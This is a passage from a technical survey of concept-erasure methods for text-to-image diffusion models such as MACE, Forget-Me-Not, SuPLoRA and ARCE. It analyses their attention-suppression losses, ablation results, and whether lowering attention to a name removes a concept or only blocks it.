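The text encoder makes such pairs especially difficult to separate. In "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray", the same tokens come before "Bill", so its embedding is identical in both prompts, and so is its key, whatever the key projection matrix. "Bill" is also one of the target tokens, so the loss reduces attention to it as well. Only the embeddings of the surname and the tokens after it can distinguish the two men.

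The images also differ. At high timesteps, a noisy picture of Clinton probably produces much the same queries as a noisy picture of any other man, so training there would suppress attention to "Bill" in portraits generally. At lower timesteps, the queries can reflect Clinton's features, and moving the key for "Bill" away from them need not reduce its attention as much in a picture of Murray.

This protection is indirect, because the edited matrices are used throughout generation. A token's key doesn't depend on the timestep, so after training, the altered key for "Bill" is already present at the first and noisiest step. Training samples only late timesteps, so it never measures or directly penalises early attention, but early attention may still change.

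Lu and colleagues report that the special density also makes training more efficient. They say it helps most with long lists of targets that share words, and only slightly with short lists or names that have no words in common. *TRACE* (2025) similarly edits the cross-attention layers in closed form, then trains the model to steer away from the target only in the late stages of generation.

### Combining many modules

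After the second stage, a user who wants to erase 100 people has 100 LoRA modules. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

Ŵ_k = W'_k + Σ_i ω_i ΔW_{k,i}

where ΔW_{k,i} is the change learned for concept i and the weights ω_i add up to one. In this sum, every module acts on every token, so the module for Bill Clinton also changes the keys of the other 99 names and those of people whom the user wants to keep. In the ablations, this did most harm to the celebrities who were supposed to survive.

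MACE instead looks for one new matrix W*_k that imitates each module on that module's own concept. The objective is

Σ_i Σ_j ‖W*_k e_ij − (W'_k + ΔW_{k,i}) e_ij‖² + λ₂ Σ_j ‖W*_k e_j^p − W_k e_j^p‖²

where e_ij is the j-th embedding that belongs to concept i. For "Clinton", the new matrix should give the key that Clinton's module would have given, and for "Stone", the key from Emma Stone's module. Clinton's module has no say about "Stone". The second sum again preserves the keys of general captions and protected concepts. This problem has the same form as the refinement, so it too has a closed-form solution, and the program repeats the calculation for the value matrices.

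The published formula leaves some doubt about which embeddings go into the first sum. Lu and colleagues explain that they feed the embeddings of the target phrases into the modules, but their list of symbols describes the same embeddings as those of co-existing words. The fusion needs both kinds. Its preservation term uses the original matrix W_k, so without the co-existing words in the first sum, nothing would make the new matrix keep the keys that the refinement gave those words.

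*MOSAIC* (2026), which adapts the fusion to a newer type of image network, interprets the two sums the same way. One transfers each module's erasing behaviour, and the other preserves the original model's response to generic concepts.

The fused matrices have the same shape as the originals, so the edited model needs no extra computation and contains no separate module that a user could unload. The fusion can also combine different kinds of targets. In one example, Lu and colleagues erased Bill Clinton and the style of the painter Brent Heighton, then tested the model with a prompt that named both.

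### Comparison with Forget-Me-Not

| | Forget-Me-Not | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Image positions in the loss | All | Those inside the target's outline |
| Timesteps in training | Uniform over the whole range | Mostly 200 to 400 |
| Weights trained with the loss | The whole U-Net or only its cross-attention layers | Rank-one changes to the key and value matrices |
| Terms that preserve other concepts | None | In the refinement and the fusion |

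The mask is the smallest change to the formula. It keeps the loss from suppressing attention in the background of the training images, where a target token may have some weight without contributing much to the target's appearance.

The timestep density spares the early steps, when the general composition forms, which should reduce unwanted changes like those Zhang and colleagues noticed in their pictures of Bill Gates. Comparing MACE with Forget-Me-Not doesn't isolate the density's effect, however, because MACE also differs in its mask, trained weights and preservation terms.

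MACE changes only the matrices that compute keys and values from the text. It leaves alone the matrices that compute queries from the image, which Forget-Me-Not trains even when it is limited to the cross-attention layers. It also leaves alone self-attention and every other part of the U-Net that doesn't take text as input. If the ability to draw Bill Clinton's face resides partly in those components, MACE can't have removed that part, only changed how a prompt reaches it.

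MACE's preservation terms act before and after the attention training, but not during it. While a LoRA module is learning to suppress "Bill Clinton", the program doesn't check whether images of Bill Murray change. The mask, the late timesteps, the rank-one update and the small number of training steps limit the damage, and the fusion then pulls the keys and values of protected names back towards what they were originally.

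The two methods also differ in how far they specify a replacement for the target. Forget-Me-Not specifies none, which Zhang and colleagues consider an advantage. MACE partly specifies one. Its refinement makes the co-existing words behave as they would beside "a person" or "art", but its suppression loss, like Forget-Me-Not's, gives the name itself no new meaning.

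## Later variants, including models without separate cross-attention

SuPLoRA, a later method, uses MACE's masked loss almost unchanged, and its developers worked on the loss's side effects. Other researchers kept only the idea of intervening where text influences the image, either by changing keys and values directly or by rescaling attention during image generation. Newer generators such as FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers, so the loss needs a different form in those models.

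### SuPLoRA: one module for related concepts

SuPLoRA addresses a weakness that MACE shows when it erases many concepts. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that erasing many celebrities also makes a model worse at drawing people in general. After MACE erased ten objects, a classifier recognised 92.9 per cent of the images of objects that the model was meant to keep. The figure fell to 79.9 per cent when MACE erased twenty objects, and to 81.3 per cent when it erased ten celebrities along with the first ten objects, even though celebrities and objects have little in common.

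SuPLoRA first sorts the targets into groups with a common parent category. A program clusters them by similarity, and a language model names the parent. Jays, macaws and bald eagles go under "bird", and celebrities go under "person". Each group then gets one LoRA module, whereas MACE trains one per target. In an ablation, grouping cut the size of the modules from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes and barely changed the other scores.

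Training minimises

L = E ‖A ⊙ M‖_F² + λ E ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)))‖²

with λ = 0.1. The first term is MACE's masked loss on the target's cross-attention map A. The second is the ordinary diffusion loss, restricted to the area outside the mask. If the training picture shows a macaw on a branch, the network must still predict the noise on the branch correctly. Neither term specifies what to draw in place of the macaw.

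Tu and colleagues added the second term, the diffusion loss, because suppression alone can damage the network's ability to denoise. They tested its effect in an ablation with separate, ordinary LoRA modules. Without the diffusion loss, classifiers recognised 4.4 per cent of the images of erased concepts and 60.5 per cent of the images of retained ones. Adding it raised these figures to 5.4 and 67.8 per cent, so it protected other concepts but made erasure slightly less effective.

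SuPLoRA's remaining change is to the LoRA module itself. In the notation used for MACE, the module adds B(De) to the key of a token with embedding e. MACE trains both thin matrices, but SuPLoRA freezes the down-projection D and trains only B. Tu and colleagues choose the rows of D to be at right angles to the main directions in the embeddings of the parent's descriptions. If an embedding lies entirely in those directions, De is zero, and training B cannot change its key. The module can therefore act only on the part of the "Adam Driver" embedding that descriptions of a person lack. A gradient step that would have changed the full matrix by ΔW changes it by ΔW DᵀD instead.

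The special choice of D matters less for the parent category than this argument suggests, because most of the gain came from simply freezing D. For images of the parent, Tu and colleagues report a CLIP score of 25.19 with ordinary LoRA, 26.08 with a random frozen D, and 26.21 with the constructed one. The construction helped more with individual people. A classifier recognised 79.1 per cent of retained celebrities with ordinary LoRA, 81.1 per cent with the random frozen D, and 83.4 per cent with the constructed one.

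Finally, a fusion step like MACE's combines the modules. The published formulas start from the original key and value matrices and have no equivalent of MACE's closed-form refinement, so the attention loss has to erase the targets without any remapping of co-existing words.

In the main test, Tu and colleagues erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four words for sexual content from Stable Diffusion v1.4, all at once:

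| | Forget-Me-Not | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased celebrities recognised | 0% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Erased objects recognised | 0% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Retained celebrities recognised | 0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Retained objects recognised | 0% | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| Detections of explicit content | 0 | 158 | 121 |

SuPLoRA was slightly worse than MACE at erasing celebrities and better on every other measure. Its lead on retained objects is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 61.5 per cent for the full method. Where Forget-Me-Not scored zero, the model was producing noise. The method was designed for one concept at a time, and Tu and colleagues extended it to the whole list by picking a random target at each training step. The celebrity and object tests used prompts that name the concept, such as "a photo of the macaw", so they measure efficacy and specificity,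 not removal.

### Attention as a locator

Receler, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses attention maps without trying to weaken them. It inserts small trainable adapters after the cross-attention layers and trains them to steer the noise prediction away from the target. To limit the damage, it turns the target's cross-attention map into a mask M by applying a threshold, and adds the penalty

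L_reg = (1/L) Σ_l ‖o_l ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

where o_l is the output of the adapter in layer l and L is the number of layers. The penalty keeps the adapters quiet outside the area where the model attends to the name. Inside it, the attention weights can stay as high as before, because the adapters change the image features after attention has delivered its content. In MACE, by contrast, the mask marks where attention must fall.

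### Changing keys and values directly

Carter (2025), in *ACE*, multiplies the keys and values of the target tokens by a gate:

K̃_j = K_j ⊙ (1 − g),  Ṽ_j = V_j ⊙ (1 − g)

An entry of g equal to 0 leaves that component unchanged, and an entry of 1 deletes it. A token whose key is set to zero still gets some attention weight, because its score q·k is 0 and exp(0) = 1 in the softmax. Setting the value to zero is what erases the token, since positions that attend to it then receive nothing from it.

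ACE first estimates g with a formula that compares the attention outputs for a prompt containing the target and a neutral prompt. It then adjusts the gates, the target's text embedding and a few normalisation parameters over about 200 training steps. The training prompts include descriptions that don't name the target, such as "a four-wheeled motorized vehicle" for a car. The loss penalises pictures in which an image classifier detects the target, and doesn't include attention weights.

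Including those descriptions in training seems to improve erasure. With 100 celebrities erased, a face recogniser still identified them in 15 per cent of the images after the formula alone, 8 per cent after training on names only, and 1.2 per cent after training that included descriptions. The evidence is thin, because *ACE* is a single-author preprint whose references to its own results tables are broken, so the numbers appear only in the running text.

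Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, also work on keys and values, but they train the matrices that produce them. Let e be the embedding of a target token, a the embedding of a broader "anchor" such as "person", W₀ the original key or value matrix and W the edited one. With cos for cosine similarity, the two main losses are

L_push = max(cos(We, W₀e) − m_push, 0)

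L_pull = max(m_pull − cos(We, W₀a) / cos(W₀e, W₀a), 0)

The push loss is positive until the angle between the new key and the old one is large enough, about 78 degrees for m_push = 0.2. The pull loss stops the key from drifting too far from the anchor. If the key for "Barack Obama" starts with a similarity of 0.5 to the key for "person", an m_pull of 0.4 requires it to keep at least 40% of that similarity, or 0.2. Using a ratio matters because starting similarities vary widely, from 0.13 to 0.88 among 50 celebrities.

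Two more terms preserve the anchor's keys and values, as well as the network's noise prediction for an empty prompt at the noisiest timestep. None of the four terms contains an attention weight. Changing a key's direction changes which image positions attend to the name, but some can still attend to it.

By default, Chatthee and colleagues apply the push to the target tokens and the end-of-text token. In an exploratory comparison, using the target tokens alone changed the background and pose less. In another of their tests, an attack that searches for prompts that bring nudity back succeeded 83 per cent of the time against their method and 92 per cent against MACE, so neither method came close to removing nudity on this test.

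### Weakening attention during generation

GUARD changes only how the model generates images, not its weights. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, designed it for memorised images, training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly when given their captions. It targets a particular picture rather than a concept, but it directly tests what weaker attention can do in an otherwise unchanged network.

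At each denoising step, the program finds the highest attention weight M_i that any image position gives to token i. It flags the token if

(M_i − μ)/σ > τ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, and τ is a threshold such as 3. It then multiplies the flagged token's scores by a factor α before the softmax. With α below one, this lowers a positive score. A negative score would move up towards zero, so the rule relies on the flagged tokens having positive scores.

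GUARD also changes the guidance formula:

ε̂ = ε_empty + s(ε_weak − ε_empty) − r(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

ε_weak is the prediction with weakened attention, and ε_prompt is the ordinary prediction. The last term pushes the image away from what the prompt would normally produce.

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the results resembled the training pictures. For near-exact copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the similarity fell from 0.875 to 0.109 with weakened attention alone, and to 0.079 with the new guidance added. For looser copies, which keep a picture's template but vary its details, it fell only from 0.776 to 0.530 and 0.517, respectively.

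The tokens responsible also differ from prompt to prompt. The end-of-text token draws unusually high attention with exact copies, but less than usual in the early steps with looser copies in Stable Diffusion v2.0. For these looser copies, an older method that always blocks the end-of-text and padding tokens left a similarity of 0.356, compared with 0.193 for GUARD. A loss that targets a fixed set of tokens could fail in the same way.

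### Joint attention in FLUX

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer that puts text tokens and image positions into one sequence. Every element of the sequence has a query, a key and a value, and a single operation covers them all:

A = softmax([Q_text; Q_image][K_text; K_image]ᵀ/√d)

The semicolons denote stacking one set of rows on top of the other. With 256 text tokens and the 4,096 image positions of a 1,024 by 1,024 picture, A has 4,352 rows and columns. The part with image rows and text columns corresponds to the cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so one can still read off a map for each word. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *EraseAnything++* that these maps still vary with the text in a regular way.

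Suppressing attention to a name has different effects in the two models, however. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, attention weight removed from a name must go to other text tokens, whereas in FLUX it can also go to other parts of the image. FLUX also updates the text tokens in every block, so information about Elon Musk can pass from his name to "garden" inside the denoising network, after the text encoder has finished. The main text encoder, T5, has no causal mask, so even "photo", which comes before the name, can carry some of that information. A CLIP encoder's summary of the prompt also reaches every block by a separate path that bypasses attention.

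The weights to be edited are also arranged differently. FLUX's first blocks have separate projection matrices for text and image, but its later blocks use the same matrices for both. Editing the key matrix in those later blocks therefore changes the image keys as well as the text keys.

Fan and colleagues conclude that older methods don't transfer directly to these models, and that attempts to transfer them leave traces of the target. Results in practice are mixed. *GEM* (2026), a later erasure method, includes Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing in its comparisons but omits Receler, because the method or its code didn't work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. Chatthee and colleagues ran the same two methods on FLUX with three targets. Unified Concept Editing left the target recognisable in 33 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent for the push–pull losses. Erased Stable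 Diffusion left it in none, but changed other concepts about six times as much as the push–pull losses did. The push–pull losses transfer fairly easily because they need only a matrix that acts on text, not an attention map.

### EraseAnything's attention term

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied attention suppression to FLUX in *EraseAnything*, which they present as the first erasure method built specifically for this kind of generator. Shilin Lu, the second author, had led the work on MACE.

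FLUX predicts a velocity v, the direction from the clean image to the noise, instead of the noise itself. In the form that Fan and colleagues give for their extended version, the erasing objective is

L_e = E ‖v_new(x_t, c) − [v(x_t, ∅) − η(v(x_t, c) − v(x_t, ∅))]‖² + γ₁ Σ_{j∈N} Σ_i A_ij

where c is a prompt with the target, ∅ the empty prompt, and N the set of target tokens. The first term is Erased Stable Diffusion's loss, applied to velocities. The second is the attention map regulariser, an attention suppression loss in a supporting role. Fan and colleagues include it because changing the velocity alone often left traces of the concept.

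The regulariser has no mask and sums the weights without squaring them, so a weight of 0.5 counts ten times as much as one of 0.05, compared with a hundred times in Forget-Me-Not. As printed, it also covers every row of the joint matrix, including the rows of other words. Lowering those entries makes it harder for information from the name to reach "garden", which a loss on image rows alone would not do.

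According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the original EraseAnything trains LoRA modules only on the text-side query and key matrices of FLUX's first blocks. Because it doesn't edit the value matrices, any erasing has to begin by changing which tokens attend to which.

Fan and colleagues also tried a cruder method, setting the target's columns to zero by hand. This worked with simple prompts, but misspellings such as "Nikke" for Nike or "soccerrs" for soccer brought the concept back because the program could no longer identify the tokens to block. The trained version shuffles the word order of its prompts so that the network can't learn to ignore a word's position instead of its meaning.

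Two further losses protect other concepts. One keeps the velocity for unrelated prompts close to the original. The other compares attention features, and should make those of "nude" resemble the features of unrelated words and differ from those of its synonym "naked". The printed formula is

L_rsc = log [Σ_i exp(F_target·F_i/T) / exp(F_target·F_synonym/T)]

where F_i belongs to an unrelated word and T is a constant. Minimising this would pull the target towards its synonym, the opposite of what the text describes, so the sign is presumably a misprint. A language model picks the unrelated words because T5's embeddings are a poor guide to meaning: the nearest neighbours of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

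EraseAnything++ adjusts the balance between erasing and preserving during training. If the preservation loss grows by more than a set tolerance, the method increases that loss's weight. It also extends the regulariser to video, averaging it over the frames.

### ARCE: drawing attention to an extra token

Schechter, Gal and colleagues (2026) suppress attention in FLUX without changing any of its weights. Their method, ARCE, which they describe in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, adds one artificial token to each attention layer. Training adjusts only this token's key and a scale factor, with the loss

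L = Σ_l (λ_e L_erase + λ_p L_pres) + λ_r L_rec

L_erase is the average attention from the image to the target tokens in layer l. L_pres is the mean squared change in the attention maps of the other words, and L_rec is the usual velocity loss on the whole image.

The extra token draws attention away from the other tokens through the softmax. Suppose that at one image position, "Spiderman" has a weight of 0.6 and the other tokens share 0.4. If the eraser token takes 0.9 of the total, the name keeps 0.06 and the rest keep 0.04. Within a layer, the new key lowers all the existing weights at a position in the same proportion. To satisfy L_pres, it therefore has to match queries from positions where the name dominates, but not queries from the rest of the image.

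During training, the eraser token carries the target's own value vector. Positions that switch their attention from "Spiderman" to the eraser token still receive Spiderman's content, so the picture hardly changes and the velocity loss can use the original images. When a user generates a picture, the program replaces that vector with the value vector of a neutral word, such as "person", so the same attention delivers that word's content instead. The choice of replacement is separate from training, which determines where attention goes.

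Schechter and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.141 in their main experiment, apparently the share of images in which a classifier still found the target. For objects and cartoon characters, two of the ten test prompts describe the target without naming it, for example "a comic character in web-patterned tights". When they attached the trained keys to versions of FLUX fine-tuned on other pictures, the accuracy on ten concepts was 0.194, about the same as the 0.20 for those categories without fine-tuning.

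### Edited weights and removable parts

The methods differ in what a user would have to do to undo them:

| Method | Trains | Original weights | Extra part needed during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuPLoRA | Key and value matrices, through LoRA | Changed | None |
| Push–pull anchoring | Key and value matrices | Changed | None |
| EraseAnything | Text-side query and key matrices, through LoRA | Changed once the LoRA is merged | None after merging |
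| ACE | Gates and a few other parameters | Mostly unchanged | Gates |
| Receler | Adapters | Unchanged | Adapters |
| ARCE | An extra key and a scale factor | Unchanged | Extra key and neutral value |
| GUARD | Nothing | Unchanged | Attention scaling and altered guidance |

Chatthee and colleagues left detachable modules out of their comparison because anyone with full access to the model can remove them. The methods they excluded for this reason include the gate from *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025). The objection matters most for models with public weights, since a company that runs a generator on its own servers can keep the module in place.

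GUARD and ARCE usually keep the target concept out of the image while leaving intact everything the original model used to draw it. Low attention to a concept's name can therefore block the concept without removing it from the model. A weight-editing method that reaches the same low attention may also have only blocked the concept.

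## What the loss constrains and what it leaves free

Forget-Me-Not's loss depends only on the attention weights on the target tokens, so networks that give those tokens the same weights on the training images have the same loss. One network may no longer be able to generate Elon Musk's face, another may still be able to but ignore his name, and a third may produce only noise. MACE's loss constrains the network even less, because it leaves out the weights outside the mask.

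This follows from the formulas alone. We can use them to work out which outcomes the loss permits, but we need experiments to find out which of those outcomes training produces.

### Where the lost attention goes

Take a single cross-attention layer in which training has changed only the keys of the target tokens. At image position i, the ratio of the weights on any two other tokens j and m is

A_ij / A_im = exp((q_i·k_j − q_i·k_m)/√d)

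The ratio between the attention weights of any two non-target tokens doesn't depend on the target tokens, so it stays the same. If the target tokens' combined weight falls from a to zero, every other weight at that position must grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − a).

How much of the concept this removes depends on what the other tokens carry. Consider an invented example for one image position and the prompt "Elon Musk in a garden". Each token's value gets a number for its concept content, from 0 for nothing about Musk to 1 for as much as his name carries. Multiplying these numbers by the attention weights and adding the results gives a concept signal:

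| Token | Concept content | Weight before | Signal before | Weight after | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.714 | 0 |
| Target tokens | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| "garden" | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Padding tokens | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.214 | 0.129 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.143 |

The name now has no weight, but 36 per cent of the signal remains. Of that remaining 0.143, the other tokens already supplied 0.10 before the edit, and redistributing the name's weight to them added the rest. The padding tokens' contribution rose from 0.09 to 0.129, which is nine-tenths of the remaining signal.

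The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Signal before | Signal after | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.143 | 36% |
| All the lost weight goes to the start token | 0.40 | 0.100 | 25% |
| All the lost weight goes to the padding tokens | 0.40 | 0.280 | 70% |
| The name keeps a weight of 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.169 | 42% |
| The padding tokens have a content of 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.036 | 11% |
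| The start token begins at 0.80, with the others reduced in proportion | 0.16 | 0.045 | 28% |
| The start token has a content of −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.071 | 20% |

The second and third rows can arise because training usually changes more than the target's keys. An update to the key matrix can also shift other tokens' keys, and then the attention weight lost by the target need not spread proportionally across the other tokens. The content of the padding tokens matters most, and it isn't zero in practice, since Lu and colleagues could generate an image of a puppy from a padding token's embedding alone.

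A start-token weight of 0.50 is low for Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average above 80 per cent at every denoising step for ordinary prompts, rising as the image took shape. Much of the lost attention may therefore go to a token that carries no information from the prompt. But Ren and colleagues point out that a small share of the attention is enough to convey the prompt's meaning. When they removed tokens in order of attention, lowest first and sparing the start token, images from ordinary prompts soon began to change, so even a small weight on a padding token can matter.

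In another test, multiplying the start token's score by a constant drew attention away from all the other tokens. With a constant of 2, some example pictures no longer looked like the celebrity named in the prompt. Shifting attention to the start token can thus remove a likeness, although here it weakened the whole prompt and not just the name.

The last row of the table allows for the fact that real values are vectors, which can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, express a token's contribution to a layer's output o_i as

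c_ij = A_ij × (‖v_j‖/‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

where v_j is the token's value vector after the layer's output projection. The cosine is negative if the token works against the output. In the language models they studied, the first token received much of the attention but contributed little, and its value vector tended to oppose those of the other tokens. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) describes a similar gap between weight and contribution for special tokens in BERT, an earlier language model. If Stable Diffusion's start token behaves in the same way, extra weight on it would actively reduce the concept signal.

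The 36 per cent signal in the example is for one position in one layer at one step. The network has 16 cross-attention layers and runs about 50 times, so the figure does not measure how much the picture looks like Musk. A weaker signal in one step could let the face drift towards another man's, so that later queries match Musk's name less well. Self-attention could also spread a surviving trace of him across the face.

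Adding the padding tokens to the loss would have a limited effect, because the loss squares each weight separately. If "Elon" and "Musk" each have a weight of 0.15, they contribute 2 × 0.15², or 0.045. A total weight of 0.15 spread evenly over 70 padding tokens contributes 70 × (0.15/70)², or about 0.0003. A loss that adds the weights without squaring them, as EraseAnything's does, would be 0.30 for the name and 0.15 for the padding.

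### Which weights the loss can change

A layer's attention map doesn't depend on that layer's value matrix, because the values enter only after the softmax. If L_m is the part of the loss that comes from layer m, the gradient for the value matrix of layer l is

∂L/∂W_V,l = Σ_{m>l} ∂L_m/∂W_V,l

The sum includes only later layers, whose queries depend on the output of layer l. For layer 5, it runs over layers 6 to 16. For layer 16, it is empty, so the gradient is zero.

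The attention loss provides no gradient for weights that act after the last attention map, including the convolution that outputs the noise prediction. This holds even when Forget-Me-Not trains the whole U-Net, although some optimisers shrink all trainable weights slightly. In MACE, LoRA updates normally start at zero, so the attention training should leave the last value matrix unchanged. Only the refinement and fusion change it.

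In the earlier layers, training favours any change to the values that makes later queries attend less to the name. Deleting Musk's features from the value of "Musk" might do this, but so might a change that keeps those features and disturbs the later queries. Changing attention indirectly, through the values, can be effective, since Lu and colleagues erased celebrities by training the value matrices alone.

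Squaring also weakens the gradient as the target token's attention weight falls. For a single target token with weight A, the gradient of A² with respect to the token's attention score (before the softmax) is 2A²(1 − A). This is 0.126 at a weight of 0.30 and about 0.0017 at 0.03, roughly 70 times smaller. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training can approach the complete suppression in the worked example but never reach it.

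The weakening matters more for MACE than for Forget-Me-Not because MACE trains mostly at late timesteps, when the start token already receives more of the attention. The target tokens then tend to have less attention weight for the loss to reduce, although positions inside the mask may differ from the average.

### Lowering the loss without removing the concept

The reasoning behind MACE's loss goes back to a method with the opposite aim. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) tried to stop Stable Diffusion from omitting objects named in the prompt, such as the frog when the prompt asks for a cat and a frog. They assumed that an object can appear only if at least one image patch attends strongly to its token. During generation, they adjusted the noisy image to raise the attention on the most neglected object, which made missing objects appear.

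Lu and colleagues apply this principle in reverse. Their inference is sound if the premise holds, but the premise is about networks that have not been trained to lower those weights. Chefer and colleagues warn that attention values may not fully reflect whether an object is in the image. In their examples, a patch could attend strongly to an animal's name while showing only a silhouette that resembled part of the animal. The concern for erasure is the opposite case, in which a concept appears even though its name receives little attention.

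Training can lower the loss most directly by moving the name's key away from the queries. This can leave the name's value unchanged, along with the self-attention layers and convolutions that turn image features into a face. Another embedding would deliver the same content if it still produced a key that matched the queries and a value similar to the name's.

MACE's rank-one updates leave many dimensions in which such embeddings could exist. The LoRA module changes the key of an embedding e by b(d·e), so an embedding at right angles to d keeps its key. Each of the 16 layers has one such direction for the keys and one for the values, so a module responds to at most 32 directions. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, and the module has no effect in at least 736 of them, so the attention training alone can't affect every embedding. This doesn't prove that any embedding in those dimensions can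 produce Musk, and the refinement and fusion make further changes.

Forget-Me-Not can also change the queries, because it trains the matrices that compute them. The image features may still contain everything needed for Musk's face, while the new query matrix maps them to queries that attend less to his name. The same matrix computes the queries for all prompts, so changing it also changes how strongly the image attends to other words.

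A cruder way to lower the loss is to raise the start token's score. Its embedding is the same in every prompt, so a key that matched more queries would draw attention away from Musk, Gates and dogs alike. The loss would fall without any change specific to Musk. Nothing in Forget-Me-Not's objective penalises this, whereas MACE's preservation terms limit it. In Tu and colleagues' test with many targets, Forget-Me-Not produced noise, which shows how badly a network can fail when the objective doesn't preserve other concepts.

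Finally, training may lower the attention weights only under the conditions in which they are measured. With MACE's eight images and late timesteps, 50 steps of training will probably never include the noisier half of the range. During generation, the edited network starts from pure noise and produces its own sequence of noisy images. The loss doesn't measure attention on these images, which may differ from the noisy pictures of Musk used in training.

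### A precedent in language models

Networks can give certain words little attention and still use the information in them. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained text classifiers with a penalty on attention to chosen words. One task was to determine a person's gender from a biography, and the penalty applied to the pronouns. In a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, attention to the pronouns fell from 96.8 per cent to almost zero, while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When the pronouns were removed from the text, the same type of network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy.

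Pruthi and colleagues then set the remaining attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. The network still classified more than 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because information from the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring words. A simpler network that did not mix information between words fell to about 50 per cent. During training, it had kept its accuracy by enlarging the pronouns' vectors, so that even a tiny attention weight passed on a usable signal.

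The comparison is limited because those classifiers also trained on the task itself, which rewarded them for continuing to use the pronouns. Forget-Me-Not's loss doesn't reward the network for continuing to draw Musk, so there is less reason to expect it to develop a new workaround such as larger value vectors. Information about the name still spreads to later tokens without that reward, because Stable Diffusion's frozen text encoder has already mixed it into them.

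### What appears in place of the target

The loss doesn't specify what should replace the erased concept. After the edit in the worked example, the layer's output is an average dominated by the start token, with some padding and a little "garden". The image the network produces from this output depends on its other weights, the rest of the prompt and the starting noise. This is why Forget-Me-Not could turn a naked man into a group of smiling women.

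Chatthee and colleagues similarly criticize losses that only push a concept away from its original representation. Such a loss "does not explicitly regulate the semantic destination of the update", so erasing Barack Obama may also suppress "person" or "man" and damage images of Will Smith. Their own push loss acts on keys and values instead of attention weights, but an attention suppression loss doesn't regulate the destination either. Tu and colleagues say MACE's loss affects the target tokens by "weakening their spatial grounding", which describes a weaker link between word and image but not what the image will contain.

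Self-attention weights don't appear in the loss either. When Forget-Me-Not trains the whole U-Net, the loss can change the self-attention layers, but only through their effect on later cross-attention queries. MACE doesn't train these layers. If the noisy image already contains part of Musk's face, the loss doesn't directly stop self-attention from using that part to complete the rest.

An empty prompt contains no target tokens, so the loss does not directly constrain what the network draws. The changed matrices still process the start and padding tokens, so the output may differ from the original model's. But a network could keep its full ability to draw Musk without a prompt and still have a loss near zero.

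### When blocking the name may be enough

Removal is still possible, because gradient descent through the whole U-Net may damage the features that make up Musk's face even though the loss doesn't require it. The loss can also affect words outside the training prompt, because an update that moves the key of "airplane" will also move the key of "aircraft" if their embeddings are similar enough.

Removing all knowledge of a concept may also be more than the user needs. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* treats avoiding an output and removing the remaining knowledge of a concept as separate objectives, and the first is enough for many purposes. Suppose a company runs a generator on its own servers and accepts only written prompts, so customers can't insert a learned embedding or start from a half-finished picture. If they can get a private person's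 likeness only by typing the person's name, a model that reliably ignores the name protects that person almost as well as one that retains no knowledge of the face. Forget-Me-Not, by Zhang and colleagues, defines forgetting in terms of the link between prompts and images, which fits this situation well.

The argument is strongest for people, since a written description rarely determines one particular face. Even then, the edit has to deal with the information that typing the name adds to the padding tokens and co-existing words. The argument is weaker for nudity, which users can request with many related words, as Chatthee and colleagues note. It is weakest for a model with public weights, because anyone can supply their own embeddings or starting images.

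## Ablations: which part of the training does the erasing

Under these formulas, an attention suppression loss could keep a concept out of an image in several ways, from moving the key for the concept's name to ruining the whole picture. An ablation adds, removes or changes one component of a method and compares the results, which can show how much that component matters. Lu et al. and Tu et al. measured recognition rates in their ablations, while Zhang et al. compared example pictures for Forget-Me-Not.

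### The celebrity test

In all of MACE's ablations, the task is to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and keep 100 others. Lu and colleagues generated 25 images of each person, or 2,500 per group, from five prompts. Three of the prompts ask for a portrait, a sketch or an oil painting of the person. The other two are, for example, "Bill Clinton in an official photo" and "an image capturing Bill Clinton at a public event".

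The GIPHY Celebrity Detector then predicts who is in each image, using one part that finds faces and another that recognises them. VentureBeat's *Giphy's Celebrity Detector can find GIFs of over 2,300 famous faces* reports that it is 96.8 per cent accurate on a public set of labelled faces. The score for each group is the share of images in which the detector's top prediction matches the name in the prompt.

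A low score for the erased celebrities can mean that the pictures show strangers or that the faces are too damaged to recognise, and the ablation tables don't distinguish between the two. All five prompts also contain the celebrity's name, so the scores measure efficacy and specificity but can't show whether the concept was removed from the model.

### MACE with and without its stages

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
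|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Closed-form refinement only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
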